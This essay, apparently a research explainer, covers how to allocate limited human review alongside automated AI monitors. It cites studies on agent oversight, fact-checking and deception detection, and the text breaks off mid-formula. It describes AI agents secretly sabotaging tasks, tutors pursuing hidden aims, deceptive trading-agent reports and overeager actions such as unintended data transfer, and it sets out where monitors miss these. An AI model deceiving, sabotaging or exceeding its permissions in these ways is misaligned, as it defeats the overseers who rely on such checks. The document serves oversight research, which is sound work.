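# Allocating Human Review in AI Oversight: When People Improve on Automated Checks and When They Add Errors

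## The allocation problem and the four outcomes of a second judgement

Organisations that build or run AI systems check what those systems produce, and software does much of the checking. An *automated check* is a classifier, a language model acting as a judge, or a monitor that gives a verdict on an output or action without human involvement. Automated checks can examine every item, but people can examine only some. The *review budget* is the number of items, or hours of work, that people can handle in a given period. Allocating human review means deciding which items people will review within that budget. A poor choice can do harm, because a reviewer may overturn a correct verdict as well as fix a wrong one.

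Safety review continues throughout the life of a system. During training, a model learns from judgements about its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers reward a model for the kinds of answer that human raters preferred. Before release, evaluators measure how often the model deceives, makes mistakes or does something dangerous. After release, monitors watch its actions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) points out that failures at any stage carry through to the systems downstream. The damage depends on the stage, because a rater who approves a fluent falsehood during training helps teach the model to produce more of them, while the same mistake in monitoring lets one bad answer through.

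The check may need a different design at each stage. In a post on its automated code reviewer, OpenAI treats verification during training and review meant for people as separate problems. A training check runs at scale and can tolerate more false alarms than comments addressed to a programmer, which take up the programmer's attention.

### A coding agent and the people who watch it

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes and runs code for a user inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit within a set folder and run local commands. It needs approval for anything else, such as a network call. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature called Auto-review, which hands these approvals to a separate AI agent. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions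 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to proceed, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Three questions to a person in 10,000 actions is very few compared with the 720 the older arrangement would have produced. Users coped badly with that arrangement. Some switched the restrictions off, and others approved commands they did not fully understand. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had written rules that allowed every command beginning with "python".

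Suppose a security team could read a few hundred of those 10,000 actions. The seven denials are obvious candidates, though the check may have been right about all of them. The 713 approvals could contain a mistake that nobody will otherwise see. In tests on synthetic cases of overeager behaviour (unintended data transfer, weakened security settings, irreversible operations), Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% and approved roughly one in ten. The 9,280 actions inside the sandbox never reached Auto-review. A monitor that scored all 10,000 actions would cover those too, but the team would still have to choose which few hundred to read.

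Human reviewers are scarce mainly because reading takes time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked single AI-written sentences for factual accuracy, and those working without assistance averaged 25.2 ratings an hour. At that pace, one person would need about 400 hours, or ten full working weeks, to check 10,000 items. The log of an agent's session is much longer than a sentence, and far fewer people can tell whether a database command is destructive than can look up a fact. Automated checks also use resources, since the study's automated rater searched the web and the researchers sampled it 50 times per sentence. But an operator can run thousands of such checks in parallel, and can buy more computation much faster than it can train more reviewers.

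### How good is the check?

In an invented day of 10,000 actions, 10 are harmful, so the *base rate* of harm is 0.1%. The check flags 9 of the 10 and lets one through, a *missed case*. It also flags 1% of the harmless actions, producing about 100 *false alarms*. Its *accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are right, is just under 99%.

That figure sounds excellent but is nearly useless, because a check that approved everything would score 99.9% and catch nothing. Of the 109 flags sent to reviewers, only 9 are real, or about one in twelve. If the base rate were 10% instead, the same check would catch 900 harmful actions and raise 90 false alarms, so ten in eleven flags would be real. Low base rates also make testing difficult. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because ordinary internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions to test on.

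Most checks produce a confidence score with each verdict, and a score can be good in two separate ways. The first is *calibration*, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the check is right. If a well-calibrated check gives 100 verdicts at 70% confidence, about 70 are correct. Jain and colleagues told some of their raters to read the AI assistant's displayed confidence in roughly this way, as the likelihood that its information had led it to the correct rating. This advice was reasonable only because the scores were fairly well calibrated.

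*Discrimination* is how well the score ranks correct verdicts above incorrect ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly picked correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly picked incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, suppose three correct verdicts have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones have scores of 0.7 and 0.5. The correct verdict has the higher score in five of the six possible correct–incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

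A check can have one of these properties without the other. If it was right 88% of the time and attached 88% confidence to every verdict, it would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5, and a team couldn't use its scores to choose what to read. If the team reads the verdicts with the lowest confidence first, only the ranking matters. Calibration matters when someone wants to compare the machine's confidence with a reviewer's, because the two numbers then have to mean the same thing.

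### Four outcomes

None of these measures describes the reviewer. When a person judges the same item as the machine, there are four possible outcomes: both are right, only the machine is right, only the person is right, or both are wrong. Here is an invented batch of 1,000 items in which the machine and the person judge every item independently.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
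| Automated check right | 740 | 140 | 880 |
| Automated check wrong | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The machine scores 88% and the humans 80%, but the humans would have corrected the machine on 60 items. A manager who looked only at the totals might wrongly conclude that the humans have nothing to add.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give names to the two cells where exactly one source is right. Write $A = 1$ when the automated check is correct and $H = 1$ when the human is correct, with 0 for an error. The *opportunity* is

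$$\Omega = \Pr(H = 1, A = 0),$$

the share of items on which a human answer would repair a machine error. It is 6% in the invented batch. What this quantity leaves out is the *override risk* (the paper's term is simply "risk"),

$$R = \Pr(H = 0, A = 1),$$

the share on which a human answer would replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. Here it is 14%.

A *router* is the rule or model that decides which items go to a person, and *deferral* is passing an item on. An *oracle router* is a hypothetical router that always picks the correct source when at least one is correct. It fails only on the 60 items that both sources get wrong, so it scores 94%. No one can build it, because it would have to know the right answer beforehand, but its score is the highest that any scheme for choosing between the two existing answers can reach.

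How far above the better single source is that ceiling? The oracle gets everything the machine gets plus the human-only items, so it beats the machine by exactly $\Omega$. By the same reasoning it beats the humans by exactly $R$. The better source is the one with the smaller gap to the oracle, and the gain is therefore

$$G = \min\{\Omega, R\}.$$

In the example, the gaps are 6 and 14 points, and the gain is 6. *Complementarity*, meaning that the combined result is more accurate than the better source alone, requires a score above 88% here, not just above the humans' 80%. The formula also shows why a combination can help only if both the machine and the reviewers make errors. If the reviewers had no override risk, sending them everything would be the best policy, and the machine's answers would add nothing to accuracy.

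Six per cent is a fairly modest opportunity compared with the 8.9% that Xu and colleagues measured on a mixed set of tasks and the 12.7% that Shi and colleagues measured on safety-relevant ones.

The totals in the margins of the table do not settle what is inside it. Keep the machine at 88% and the humans at 80%, and suppose that their errors were statistically independent. Both would then be wrong on 0.12 × 0.20 = 2.4% of items, the opportunity would be 9.6%, and the oracle would reach 97.6%. At the other extreme, the humans might err on every one of the machine's 120 mistakes. The opportunity would be zero and the oracle would do no better than the machine. Shi and colleagues call the gap between the actual rate of shared errors and the rate under independence the *excess joint error*,

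$$C_{\text{err}} = e_{AH} - e_A \, e_H,$$

where $e_A$ and $e_H$ are the error rates of the machine and the humans, and $e_{AH}$ is the share of items that both get wrong. In the invented batch it is 6.0 − 2.4 = 3.6 points. Those 3.6 points come straight off both the opportunity (9.6 down to 6) and the override risk (17.6 down to 14). Anyone who wants to know whether reviewers will help therefore has to collect human and machine verdicts on the same items. Two accuracy figures from separate tests will not do.

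The reviewers' accuracy is also more informative when split by whether the machine was right. In the table, they are correct on 740 of the 880 items that the machine gets right (84%), but on only 60 of the 120 that it gets wrong (50%). Suppose some form of assistance pulls them towards the machine's answers, so that they are correct on 800 of the 880 and 30 of the 120. A team that tracked only overall accuracy would record an improvement, from 80% to 83%, even though the opportunity had halved from 60 items to 30.

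### Spending the review budget

A real team cannot consult an oracle, and in the simplest arrangement it accepts the reviewer's answer on whatever it sends for review. Shi and colleagues show that the resulting accuracy is

$$a + \Omega_{\text{rev}} - R_{\text{rev}},$$

where $a$ is the machine's accuracy, $\Omega_{\text{rev}}$ is the share of all items that only the human gets right and that go to review, and $R_{\text{rev}}$ is the share that only the machine gets right and that go to review. Items on which both are right or both are wrong take up reviewers' time and leave the score where it was.

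Suppose the team has time to review 200 of the 1,000 items and picks them at random. The sample should contain about 12 human-only items, 28 machine-only items and 160 on which the choice makes no difference. The expected number of correct answers therefore falls from 880 to 864, or 86.4%. Reviewing more items at random lowers expected accuracy further, to 84.8% for 400 items and to the humans' own 80% for all 1,000.

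With a better router, the team might review only 100 items, of which 40 are human-only, 20 are machine-only and 40 make no difference. Accuracy would rise by 2 points to 90%, whereas the earlier review took twice the work and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

The router that chose this pile captured a third of the available gain. A perfect choice of 100 items would have included all 60 of the human-only ones and reached 94%. The router also picked up machine-only items at a higher rate than chance, 20% against 14% in the whole batch. This seems realistic, because a router that selects difficult items will also select some that are difficult for people. The pile is still worth reviewing because, when exactly one source is right, it is the human in two-thirds of cases, compared with 30% across the batch. Review breaks even when that share is one half, and rules for choosing cases are meant to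 keep it above that.

This arithmetic treats every error as equally bad, which safety teams rarely believe. If the 12 corrections in the random 200 were harmful actions that the check had missed, and the 28 new errors were harmless actions that reviewers blocked, many teams would accept the lower accuracy. In the reverse case, where reviewers approved attacks that the check had caught, the 1.6-point loss would badly understate the damage. A team can account for this by weighting errors by the harm they do instead of counting correct answers. The four outcomes stay the same, but the team then needs to know which kinds of error fall under each one.

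### Clinical and statistical prediction

Researchers were studying when a person should overrule a formula long before language models existed. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules, on matters such as whether a parolee would reoffend, and found that the rules were seldom worse and often better. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that later reviews agree. It cites a review from 2000 of 136 predictions, in which mechanical methods were ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46%, the two were close in 48%, and clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%.

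Meehl allowed for exceptions, such as a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this week. A clinician who knows about the leg is right to ignore the 90% figure. Meehl said one should count how often clinicians are right when they insist that a case is different. In the table's terms, this means comparing the number of human-only items with the number of machine-only items among the overrides.

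Recht argues that comparing people with formulas favours the formula almost by design, because both are judged on averages. For cases with identical recorded data, the prediction with the best average score depends only on how often the outcome occurred among them. Suppose 100 actions have the same record and 3 are harmful. Calling every one "harmless" is right 97 times, and a person who sees only that record cannot reliably do better.

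The argument leaves two possible sources of human-only items. Either the reviewer knows something missing from the check's input, like the broken leg, or the check falls short of the best rule for the input it has. Such imperfect checks are probably common. Recht notes that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy as the population they describe changes, so a monitor tuned on one generation of coding agents may well be less accurate on the next.

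## Where human and automated raters make different mistakes

In three linked studies published between October 2025 and October 2026, researchers gave the same items to people and AI models and recorded who got each one right. Rishub Jain co-led the first study at Google DeepMind, then led two broader follow-ups through SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research. The human raters were paid participants from the online platform Prolific. Several raters judged each item, and the researchers usually took the most common answer, called the *committee answer*, as the human verdict.

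### Three measurements of the overlap

Jain and colleagues studied fact-checking, a real safety problem that people already find hard. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini had given to users and treated labels from high-quality raters as the truth. Their automated rater, which checked each sentence claim by claim, was right on 87.7% of them. The 475 participants, screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, averaged 75.1% individually. Their committee answers, from five or six people on average, reached 80.6%.

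The machine scored much higher than the committees overall, but on the 280 sentences where its repeated runs agreed least, it scored 60.5% and the committees scored 71.3%.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* covers a wider range of tasks. Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including graduate-level science questions, long stories with comprehension questions, logic puzzles, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving someone. They left one source of 300 short factual questions out of the main analysis because OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of its test questions correctly. Of the remaining 1,586 items, 952 formed the test set, on which GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and the committees scored 49.9%.

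The opportunity was 8.9%. If it was the same on the test items, the override risk there was about 28%, because the two must differ by the 19-point accuracy gap. The participants could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so some of their errors may have come from AI.

Shi and colleagues tested raters on 3,957 oversight questions from eight datasets, such as whether a household robot should refuse an instruction or whether a trading agent's report to its manager is deceptive. The 416 raters made 35,613 judgements, some with AI assistance and some without. Unassisted committees of three were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The committees were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and wrong where Sonnet was right on 15.5% (the override risk). With Google's Gemini 3 Flash in place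 of Sonnet, the opportunity was 13.2% and the override risk 14.2%.

When exactly one source was right, it was the committee about 45% of the time in the study by Shi and colleagues and about 24% of the time in the study by Xu and colleagues. Both shares are below the 50% at which review breaks even, but the gap a router must close is much smaller at 45%.

These figures are for committees, which use up the review budget quickly. On the search questions in the suite that Shi and colleagues built, single raters averaged 71.2% and committees 80.4%. Against Sonnet, voting cut the override risk from about 19% to 11% but barely changed the opportunity, which was about 9% for single raters and 10% for committees. The second and third reviewers helped here mainly by outvoting a colleague who would have overridden a correct answer.

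### Patterns by task

The table gives accuracy on a selection of tasks, starting with those where people did best relative to the automated raters. The GPT-5-mini rows come from Xu and colleagues and the Sonnet 4.6 rows from Shi and colleagues.

| Task | Test items | Committee | Model | Model's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should a household robot carry out this task? | 511 | 84.7% | Sonnet 4.6 | 78.3% |
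| Is an AI tutor pursuing a hidden aim? | 60 | 83.3% | GPT-5-mini | 81.7% |
| Is an assistant's last message deceptive? | 371 | 46.9% | Sonnet 4.6 | 46.6% |
| Factual questions needing a web search | 240 | 80.4% | Sonnet 4.6 | 81.2% |
| Is an assistant promoting a false answer? | 60 | 73.3% | GPT-5-mini | 81.7% |
| Is an agent secretly sabotaging its work? | 64 | 42.2% | GPT-5-mini | 57.8% |
| Factual questions needing a web search | 180 | 69.4% | GPT-5-mini | 86.7% |
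| Comprehension of a long story | 180 | 61.1% | GPT-5-mini | 80.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3% | GPT-5-mini | 68.2% |
| Logic and language puzzles | 232 | 29.7% | GPT-5-mini | 61.6% |
| When should groups be treated differently? | 58 | 37.9% | Sonnet 4.6 | 84.5% |

Xu and colleagues read through the disagreements to find their causes. Among the search questions, all 12 that only the people got right needed a single lookup, for example, to find the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. Those that only the model got right needed a chain of facts, for example, to find who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born.

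People and the model caught different kinds of deception. In the hidden-aim transcripts, people caught a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model caught suspicious links disguised as teaching material. In the sabotage transcripts, from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, people caught behaviour that resembles everyday fraud, such as social media manipulation, while the model caught wrong amounts in a routine allocation, which a reader finds only by comparing every action with the instructions.

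People do relatively well at detecting deception in the sense that they make different mistakes from GPT-5-mini, but they are not generally better at it. They beat the model on only one deception task, the hidden-aim set, and by a single transcript out of 60.

The sabotage scores also depend on an odd definition of deception. Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed its harmful side task, so a reviewer who spotted a failed attempt could be marked wrong. About two-thirds of the 106 transcripts were labelled deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every time would have scored around 67%, higher than both the committees and the model. Committees scored about 42% on SHADE-Arena in the earlier study and about 61% in the later one, and I would be cautious about basing a policy on either number.

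Some of the other differences look like differences in caution. On household-robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, the committees that Shi and colleagues assembled correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that the committees accepted. But the committees also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 1 that they accepted. On reports from trading agents, the committees were more trusting than Sonnet. They cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet wrongly flagged and wrongly flagged only 2 that Sonnet cleared, but they missed 4 deceptive reports that Sonnet caught. Where people and an automated check differ mainly in how readily they raise an alarm, a team may get part of the benefit of human review by moving the check's threshold, which takes no review time.

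Human raters did worst on bias and fairness. These questions, which the researchers built from legislation and medical sources, concern cases where treating groups differently may be justified. Lay raters probably did not know the rules, and 58 test items are too few to conclude much more.

### Correlated errors

A team can get a second opinion from people or from another model. Shi and colleagues compared the two options using $\phi$, the correlation between two sources' records of right and wrong answers. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both sources fail on exactly the same items. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between people and a model. An oracle that picked the better answer on each test item would have scored 78.1–79.1% when choosing between a model and the human committee, compared with 74.9% when choosing between the two models. The committees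 also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues had worked out conditions for this kind of gain in 2022. As Jain and colleagues summarise the result, a hybrid can outperform both of its members when their errors are sufficiently decorrelated. For a choice between two existing answers, the excess joint error from the previous section equals $\phi\sqrt{e_A(1-e_A)\,e_H(1-e_H)}$. When the machine is the more accurate source, the opportunity therefore reaches zero at

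$$\phi = \sqrt{\frac{e_A(1-e_H)}{e_H(1-e_A)}}.$$

In the invented batch of 1,000 items, that limit is 0.74 and the actual correlation is 0.28. If the machine is 95% accurate and reviewers are 62.5% accurate, the limit falls to 0.30. The limit on overlap between their errors gets lower as reviewers become less accurate relative to the machine.

Combining people and AI has often failed to improve results, even when it could have in theory. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that human–AI teams on average did worse than the better of the two alone. *ComplLLM* (2026), a paper on training language models to find information that decision-makers have overlooked, still cites that average as its starting point. The experiments behind the average involve older systems, so it describes past teams better than it predicts how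 future ones will perform. The meta-analysis also found, as Jain and colleagues report, that teams were more likely to gain when the people alone were better than the AI, which fits the formula above.

### Overruling a good lie detector

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, show how people can lose the benefit of a more accurate machine. They gave 373 people short accounts of events such as surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines at work. Half of the accounts in the pool contained lies. Each account came with a verdict from an AI lie detector, on a scale from confidently deceptive to confidently truthful, and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The detector was fictitious. The researchers, who knew which accounts were true, set its verdicts to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

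They scored the results by AUROC, which here measures how well the ratings ranked true accounts above false ones. The strong detector scored 0.90 alone and 0.76 after people adjusted its verdicts. The weak detector scored 0.54 alone and 0.57 when people worked with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Participants mostly adjusted ratings towards "truthful". When the strong detector classified an account as deceptive, they moved the rating that way by about 17 points on a 100-point scale. When it classified an account as truthful, they moved the rating towards "deceptive" by only about 3 points. They may have resisted deceptive classifications because people usually assume that others are honest, and because accusing someone has negative social consequences. Participants who thought they were better than the detector also departed from its ratings more.

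Participants resisted confident accusations the most. This was somewhat reasonable, because the researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be right. A real detector's confidence might have deserved more weight. The participants also had only the text, whereas a reviewer of an agent's actions can often open the file or check the recipient. Still, the same tendency to trust that helped people clear honest trading reports made judgments worse here, so whether it helps depends on which way the automated check errs.

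### Does the reviewer know anything the machine does not?

If the items in the invented batch were yes-or-no questions, flipping a coin would offer about the same opportunity for improvement as the reviewers did, because it would give the right answer on about 60 of the machine's 120 errors, the same number the reviewers corrected.

Something similar may be happening in real data. One task in Shi and colleagues' suite was to pick which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Committees matched the user on 46.1% of 412 test pairs and Sonnet on 53.4%, and neither result is clearly different from guessing. An oracle that chose the correct answer whenever either of them had it would have scored 70.4%. Most of that apparent gain could come from lucky guesses, which no real router could identify in advance.

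Reviewers in the invented batch disagree with the machine on 50% of its errors but only 16% of its correct verdicts, whereas a coin flip would disagree on half of each. Their disagreement is therefore evidence that the machine is wrong. This evidence might be weak, because people also guess more on difficult items, and those are the items that machines get wrong.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that deals with this by comparing like with like. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $\hat{Y}$ the reviewer's verdict and $X$ the information available to the machine. If the reviewer adds nothing, then

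$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp \hat{Y} \mid X,$$

meaning that among cases with the same $X$, the verdict is unrelated to the outcome. The test looks for evidence against that claim:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded information is identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the reviewer's errors on these cases.
3. For each pair, flip a coin, and on heads swap the reviewer's two verdicts. Count the errors again.
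4. Repeat the swapping many times, and find how often the swapped verdicts do as well as the real ones.

If the reviewer knows only what is in $X$, which member of a pair got which verdict is arbitrary, so swapping the verdicts should not make them worse on average. If the real verdicts do better than nearly all the swapped versions, the reviewer must have been using information outside $X$.

A team can test whether a reviewer adds information to a monitor's suspicion score by looking at pairs of actions with the same score. The useful pairs have one harmful and one harmless action, and the reviewer flags one and passes the other, so the reviewer is either right about both or wrong about both. In any other pair, swapping the reviewer's verdicts would leave the number of errors unchanged. If there are 20 useful pairs and the reviewer is right in 15, random guessing would do at least that well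 about 2% of the time. If the reviewer is right in only 11, guessing would do at least that well about 41% of the time, and the team would have learned very little.

If $X$ is everything the machine could have read, a positive result means the reviewer has outside knowledge, like Meehl's clinician who knows about the broken leg. If $X$ is only the machine's score, as in the monitor example, the reviewer may just be making better use of the same log, and a better monitor might achieve the same improvement.

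Alur and colleagues tried the test on emergency-room decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test still found strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information missing from the score.

The test rarely finds exact matches when the inputs are detailed, and poor matches raise the chance of a false positive. A negative result may only mean that there were too few pairs. A positive result shows that useful information exists, but not how useful it is.

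Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, put a value on it. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how every signal relates to the outcome and always takes the best action. Write $B(M)$ for the average payoff this decision-maker could achieve from the machine's verdicts alone, and $B(M,H)$ for the payoff from the machine's and the reviewers' verdicts together. The reviewers' added value is

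$$B(M,H) - B(M).$$

A team can estimate how much human verdicts add to the machine's by training two models to predict the outcome. One uses only the machine's verdicts, and the other uses both the machine's and the humans' verdicts. The team then picks the best action under each model's predictions and compares the average payoffs. The predictions need to be well calibrated, and the team should check them on data left out of training. Otherwise, the model with more inputs may look better just because it fits the training data more closely.

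In the invented batch, again with yes-or-no verdicts, this value is zero if all errors are equally bad. The machine is right in 70% of disagreements, so an ideal decision-maker who sees only these verdicts always sides with it. The reviewers' verdicts carry some information, but not enough to change any decision.

Now suppose the machine approved 500 of the items, the errors are spread evenly, and missing a harmful action is five times as bad as blocking a harmless one, which counts as a loss of one unit. Reviewers object to 100 of the approved actions, and 30 of those are harmful. Ignoring the objections leads to a loss of 150 units, while blocking all 100 actions leads to a loss of 70. Acting on the reviewers' objections is now much better than ignoring them, even though the reviewers are no more accurate than before.

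*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same calculation in reverse, measuring how much an AI adds to what a person already knows. An AI can become more accurate without adding much if it improves only on things the person could already see. An AI that is valuable to a novice may add almost nothing for an expert. Similarly, training reviewers to be better at what the automated check already does well should raise their accuracy but barely change how much they add to the check.

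### Raters, items and models

The raters in all three studies were lay people, unlike a security engineer reading logs from a familiar system. Xu and colleagues say that experts could produce different results, particularly on the science questions. Lay raters can also improve. In a later round by Jain and colleagues, individual accuracy on the fact-checking set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, which they attribute to practice. But expertise does not always help. Research reviewed by Loconte and colleagues found that police officers are not significantly better than other people at spotting lies.

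The choice of items probably matters more. Shi and colleagues admitted a dataset only if a screening model scored below 70% on it. They rejected a test for hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%, and a test for reward hacking, where a model games its training signal, because it scored 96%. This is a sensible way to study complementarity, but it means the 12.7% opportunity describes tasks chosen because models fail at them. If such tasks made up a tenth of a team's traffic and the check were nearly perfect on the rest, the opportunity across all traffic would be a little over 1%. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, selected partly for evidence that AI clearly beats lay people, so the rise from 8.9% to 12.7% between the two studies is not a trend.

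The models in these studies are also weaker than the best models of late 2026. People can improve on an automated check only by correcting its errors, so if it is wrong on 3% of items, they can add at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. These studies don't show whether people will be able to spot the errors that stronger models still make. Weaker models will stay relevant for some time, though, because a monitor that reads every action has to be cheap to run.

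The task patterns may not generalize well either. Shi and colleagues turned the patterns from the earlier study into written rules for choosing between human and machine, but on average the rules did no better than using the AI alone. The researchers suggest that human advantages may be highly specific to the domain. If so, a team would have to collect paired verdicts from its own traffic.

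## Choosing cases under a fixed review budget

Suppose a team has collected such paired verdicts and knows roughly how often its automated check and its reviewers are right on each kind of item. It still needs a rule for choosing which items people should review. Starting with the items on which the check is least confident, as many teams would, works only if reviewers do better than the check on those items.

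### The reject option

The *reject option*, which lets a machine leave a case without an answer, goes back to early research on character recognition. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads characters should use this option. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) then gave the general relation between how often such a machine rejects a character and how often it errs.

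Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the automated check is right on item $x$, $L(x)$ the harm that an error on it would do, and $c(x)$ the cost of a review in the same units. Accepting the machine's verdict costs $(1-a(x))L(x)$ on average, so Chow's rule is to defer when

$$(1-a(x))\,L(x) > c(x).$$

If an error counts as a loss of 10 units and a review as a loss of 1, the team should send to a human reviewer every item on which the automated check is less than 90% likely to be right.

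Few teams can measure the harm of a leaked password in the same units as ten minutes of an engineer's time, and they don't need to. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that if a team instead fixes the share of items the machine must handle, or the error rate it will tolerate on them, the best strategy is still to defer the items whose expected harm is above some threshold. The review budget can therefore set the threshold. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow considered a cap on the rate of refusals in 1957. The paper recommends a cap where the bottleneck is how fast someone can process the refused items.

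### Expected gain

Chow's inequality charges the team for a review but never for a reviewer's mistake, so it treats every deferred item as solved. If the reviewer is right with probability $h(x)$, deferring costs $c(x) + (1-h(x))L(x)$. Deferral is worthwhile when that is less than $(1-a(x))L(x)$, which rearranges to

$$V(x) = (h(x)-a(x))\,L(x) - c(x) > 0.$$

The *expected gain* from reviewing item $x$, $V(x)$, is (the human's chance of being right, $h(x)$, minus the machine's) times the harm at stake, minus the cost of the review. If the human is always right, so that $h(x)=1$, this gives Chow's rule.

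Chow's rule still works well when a reviewer is imperfect but equally reliable on every item. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proved that a constant human loss can be added to the cost of review. The rule can fail when people's accuracy varies from item to item. In the paper's example, a model is bad at spotting melanomas that lack pigment and passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

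The difference $h(x)-a(x)$ also equals the item's opportunity minus its override risk, because the chance that the reviewer and the automated check are both right cancels out. A router that estimates this difference therefore predicts whether reviewing each item is more likely to correct an error than to add one.

With a fixed budget, the team also needs $t(x)$, the minutes a review takes. It ranks items by $V(x)/t(x)$ and reviews them in order until the hours run out or the next item has no positive gain. Finding the best set of indivisible items is harder (the knapsack problem), but the ranking falls short of the best set by less than the gain from one item, which a team that reads hundreds of items can ignore.

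### An example with three groups

In an invented batch of 10,000 items, the check and the reviewers have these records.

| Group | Items | Check right | Reviewers right | Correct answers gained per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1,000 | 55% | 50% | −0.05 |
| Y | 500 | 80% | 92% | +0.12 |
| Z | 8,500 | 97% | 90% | −0.07 |

The check alone gets 9,195 items right, and the team can review 500. If the team reviews the least certain items, all 500 come from group X and it loses 25 correct answers, only slightly fewer than the roughly 29 it would lose by picking 500 at random from the whole batch. If it reviews group Y instead, it gains 60 correct answers.

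The check's uncertainty was accurate. It is wrong far more often in X than anywhere else, and perfect reviewers would have added 225 correct answers there, compared with 100 in Y. But human reviewers also do worst in X. X might contain commands whose effect depends on files that neither the check nor the reviewer can see.

Doubling the budget to 1,000 reviews would not help if each item gets one reviewer. Once the team has read all of Y, every further review lowers expected accuracy, and reviewing the entire batch would leave only 8,610 correct answers.

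Dividing items into finer groups can improve the result. Suppose X contains 200 items of a recognisable type on which reviewers are right 75% of the time, while the check is still right 55% of the time. Reviewing these items gains an average of 0.20 correct answers per item, so they go to the top of the list. Reviewing them and 300 items from Y gains 76 correct answers instead of 60.

### Unequal harm and review time

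Suppose Y consists of 400 file edits and 100 database commands, with the same 12-point human advantage on both. An error on a file edit causes a loss of 1 unit, and a review takes 2 minutes. An error on a database command causes a loss of 5 units, and a review takes 20 minutes. The team has 1,000 minutes.

Reviewing the edits first saves more in total because it saves 0.06 units per minute, compared with 0.03 for the database commands, even though the average saving per review is 0.12 units for an edit and 0.60 for a database command. Reviewers who start with the edits finish all 400 in 800 minutes, have time left for 10 database commands, and save 54 units. If they start with the database commands, they get through 50 of them and save 30 units. Starting with the database commands becomes the better choice once an error on one causes a loss of more than 10 units.

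Harm can also depend on the kind of error, in which case accuracy alone doesn't determine whether review helps or hurts. In general, the net gain from reviewing a case is the expected harm from the machine's verdict, minus the expected harm from the reviewer's verdict, minus the cost of review.

In group Z, reviewers are 7 points less accurate than the check. Suppose the check's only errors there are letting through 3 harmful actions in every 100 items, while reviewers let through 1 and wrongly block 9. If a missed harmful action counts as 20 units of harm and a wrongful block as 1, the check's verdicts cause 60 units per 100 items and the reviewers' cause 29, so each review in Z prevents an average of 0.31 units. If all the errors in Y are wrongful blocks, a review there prevents only 0.12. With equal review times, the team should now use its 500 reviews on Z, which would prevent 155 units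 of harm but produce 35 fewer correct verdicts. If reviews took 6 minutes in Z and 2 in Y, reviewing Y would again prevent more harm per minute, though only slightly.

### Learning to defer

The team in the example knew $a(x)$ and $h(x)$ for three clear-cut groups. Real items differ in many ways at once, so *learning to defer* trains a model on examples to compare $a(x)$ with $h(x)$.

Madras and colleagues gave a neural network two outputs, a prediction and a decision about whether to pass the item on. For training item $i$, let $y_i$ be the true answer, $g_i$ the model's prediction and $d_i$ the human decision-maker's. Let $K$ be the set of items that the model keeps and $P$ the set that it passes on. Training minimises

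$$\sum_{i\in K} \ell(g_i, y_i) + \sum_{i\in P} \ell(d_i, y_i),$$

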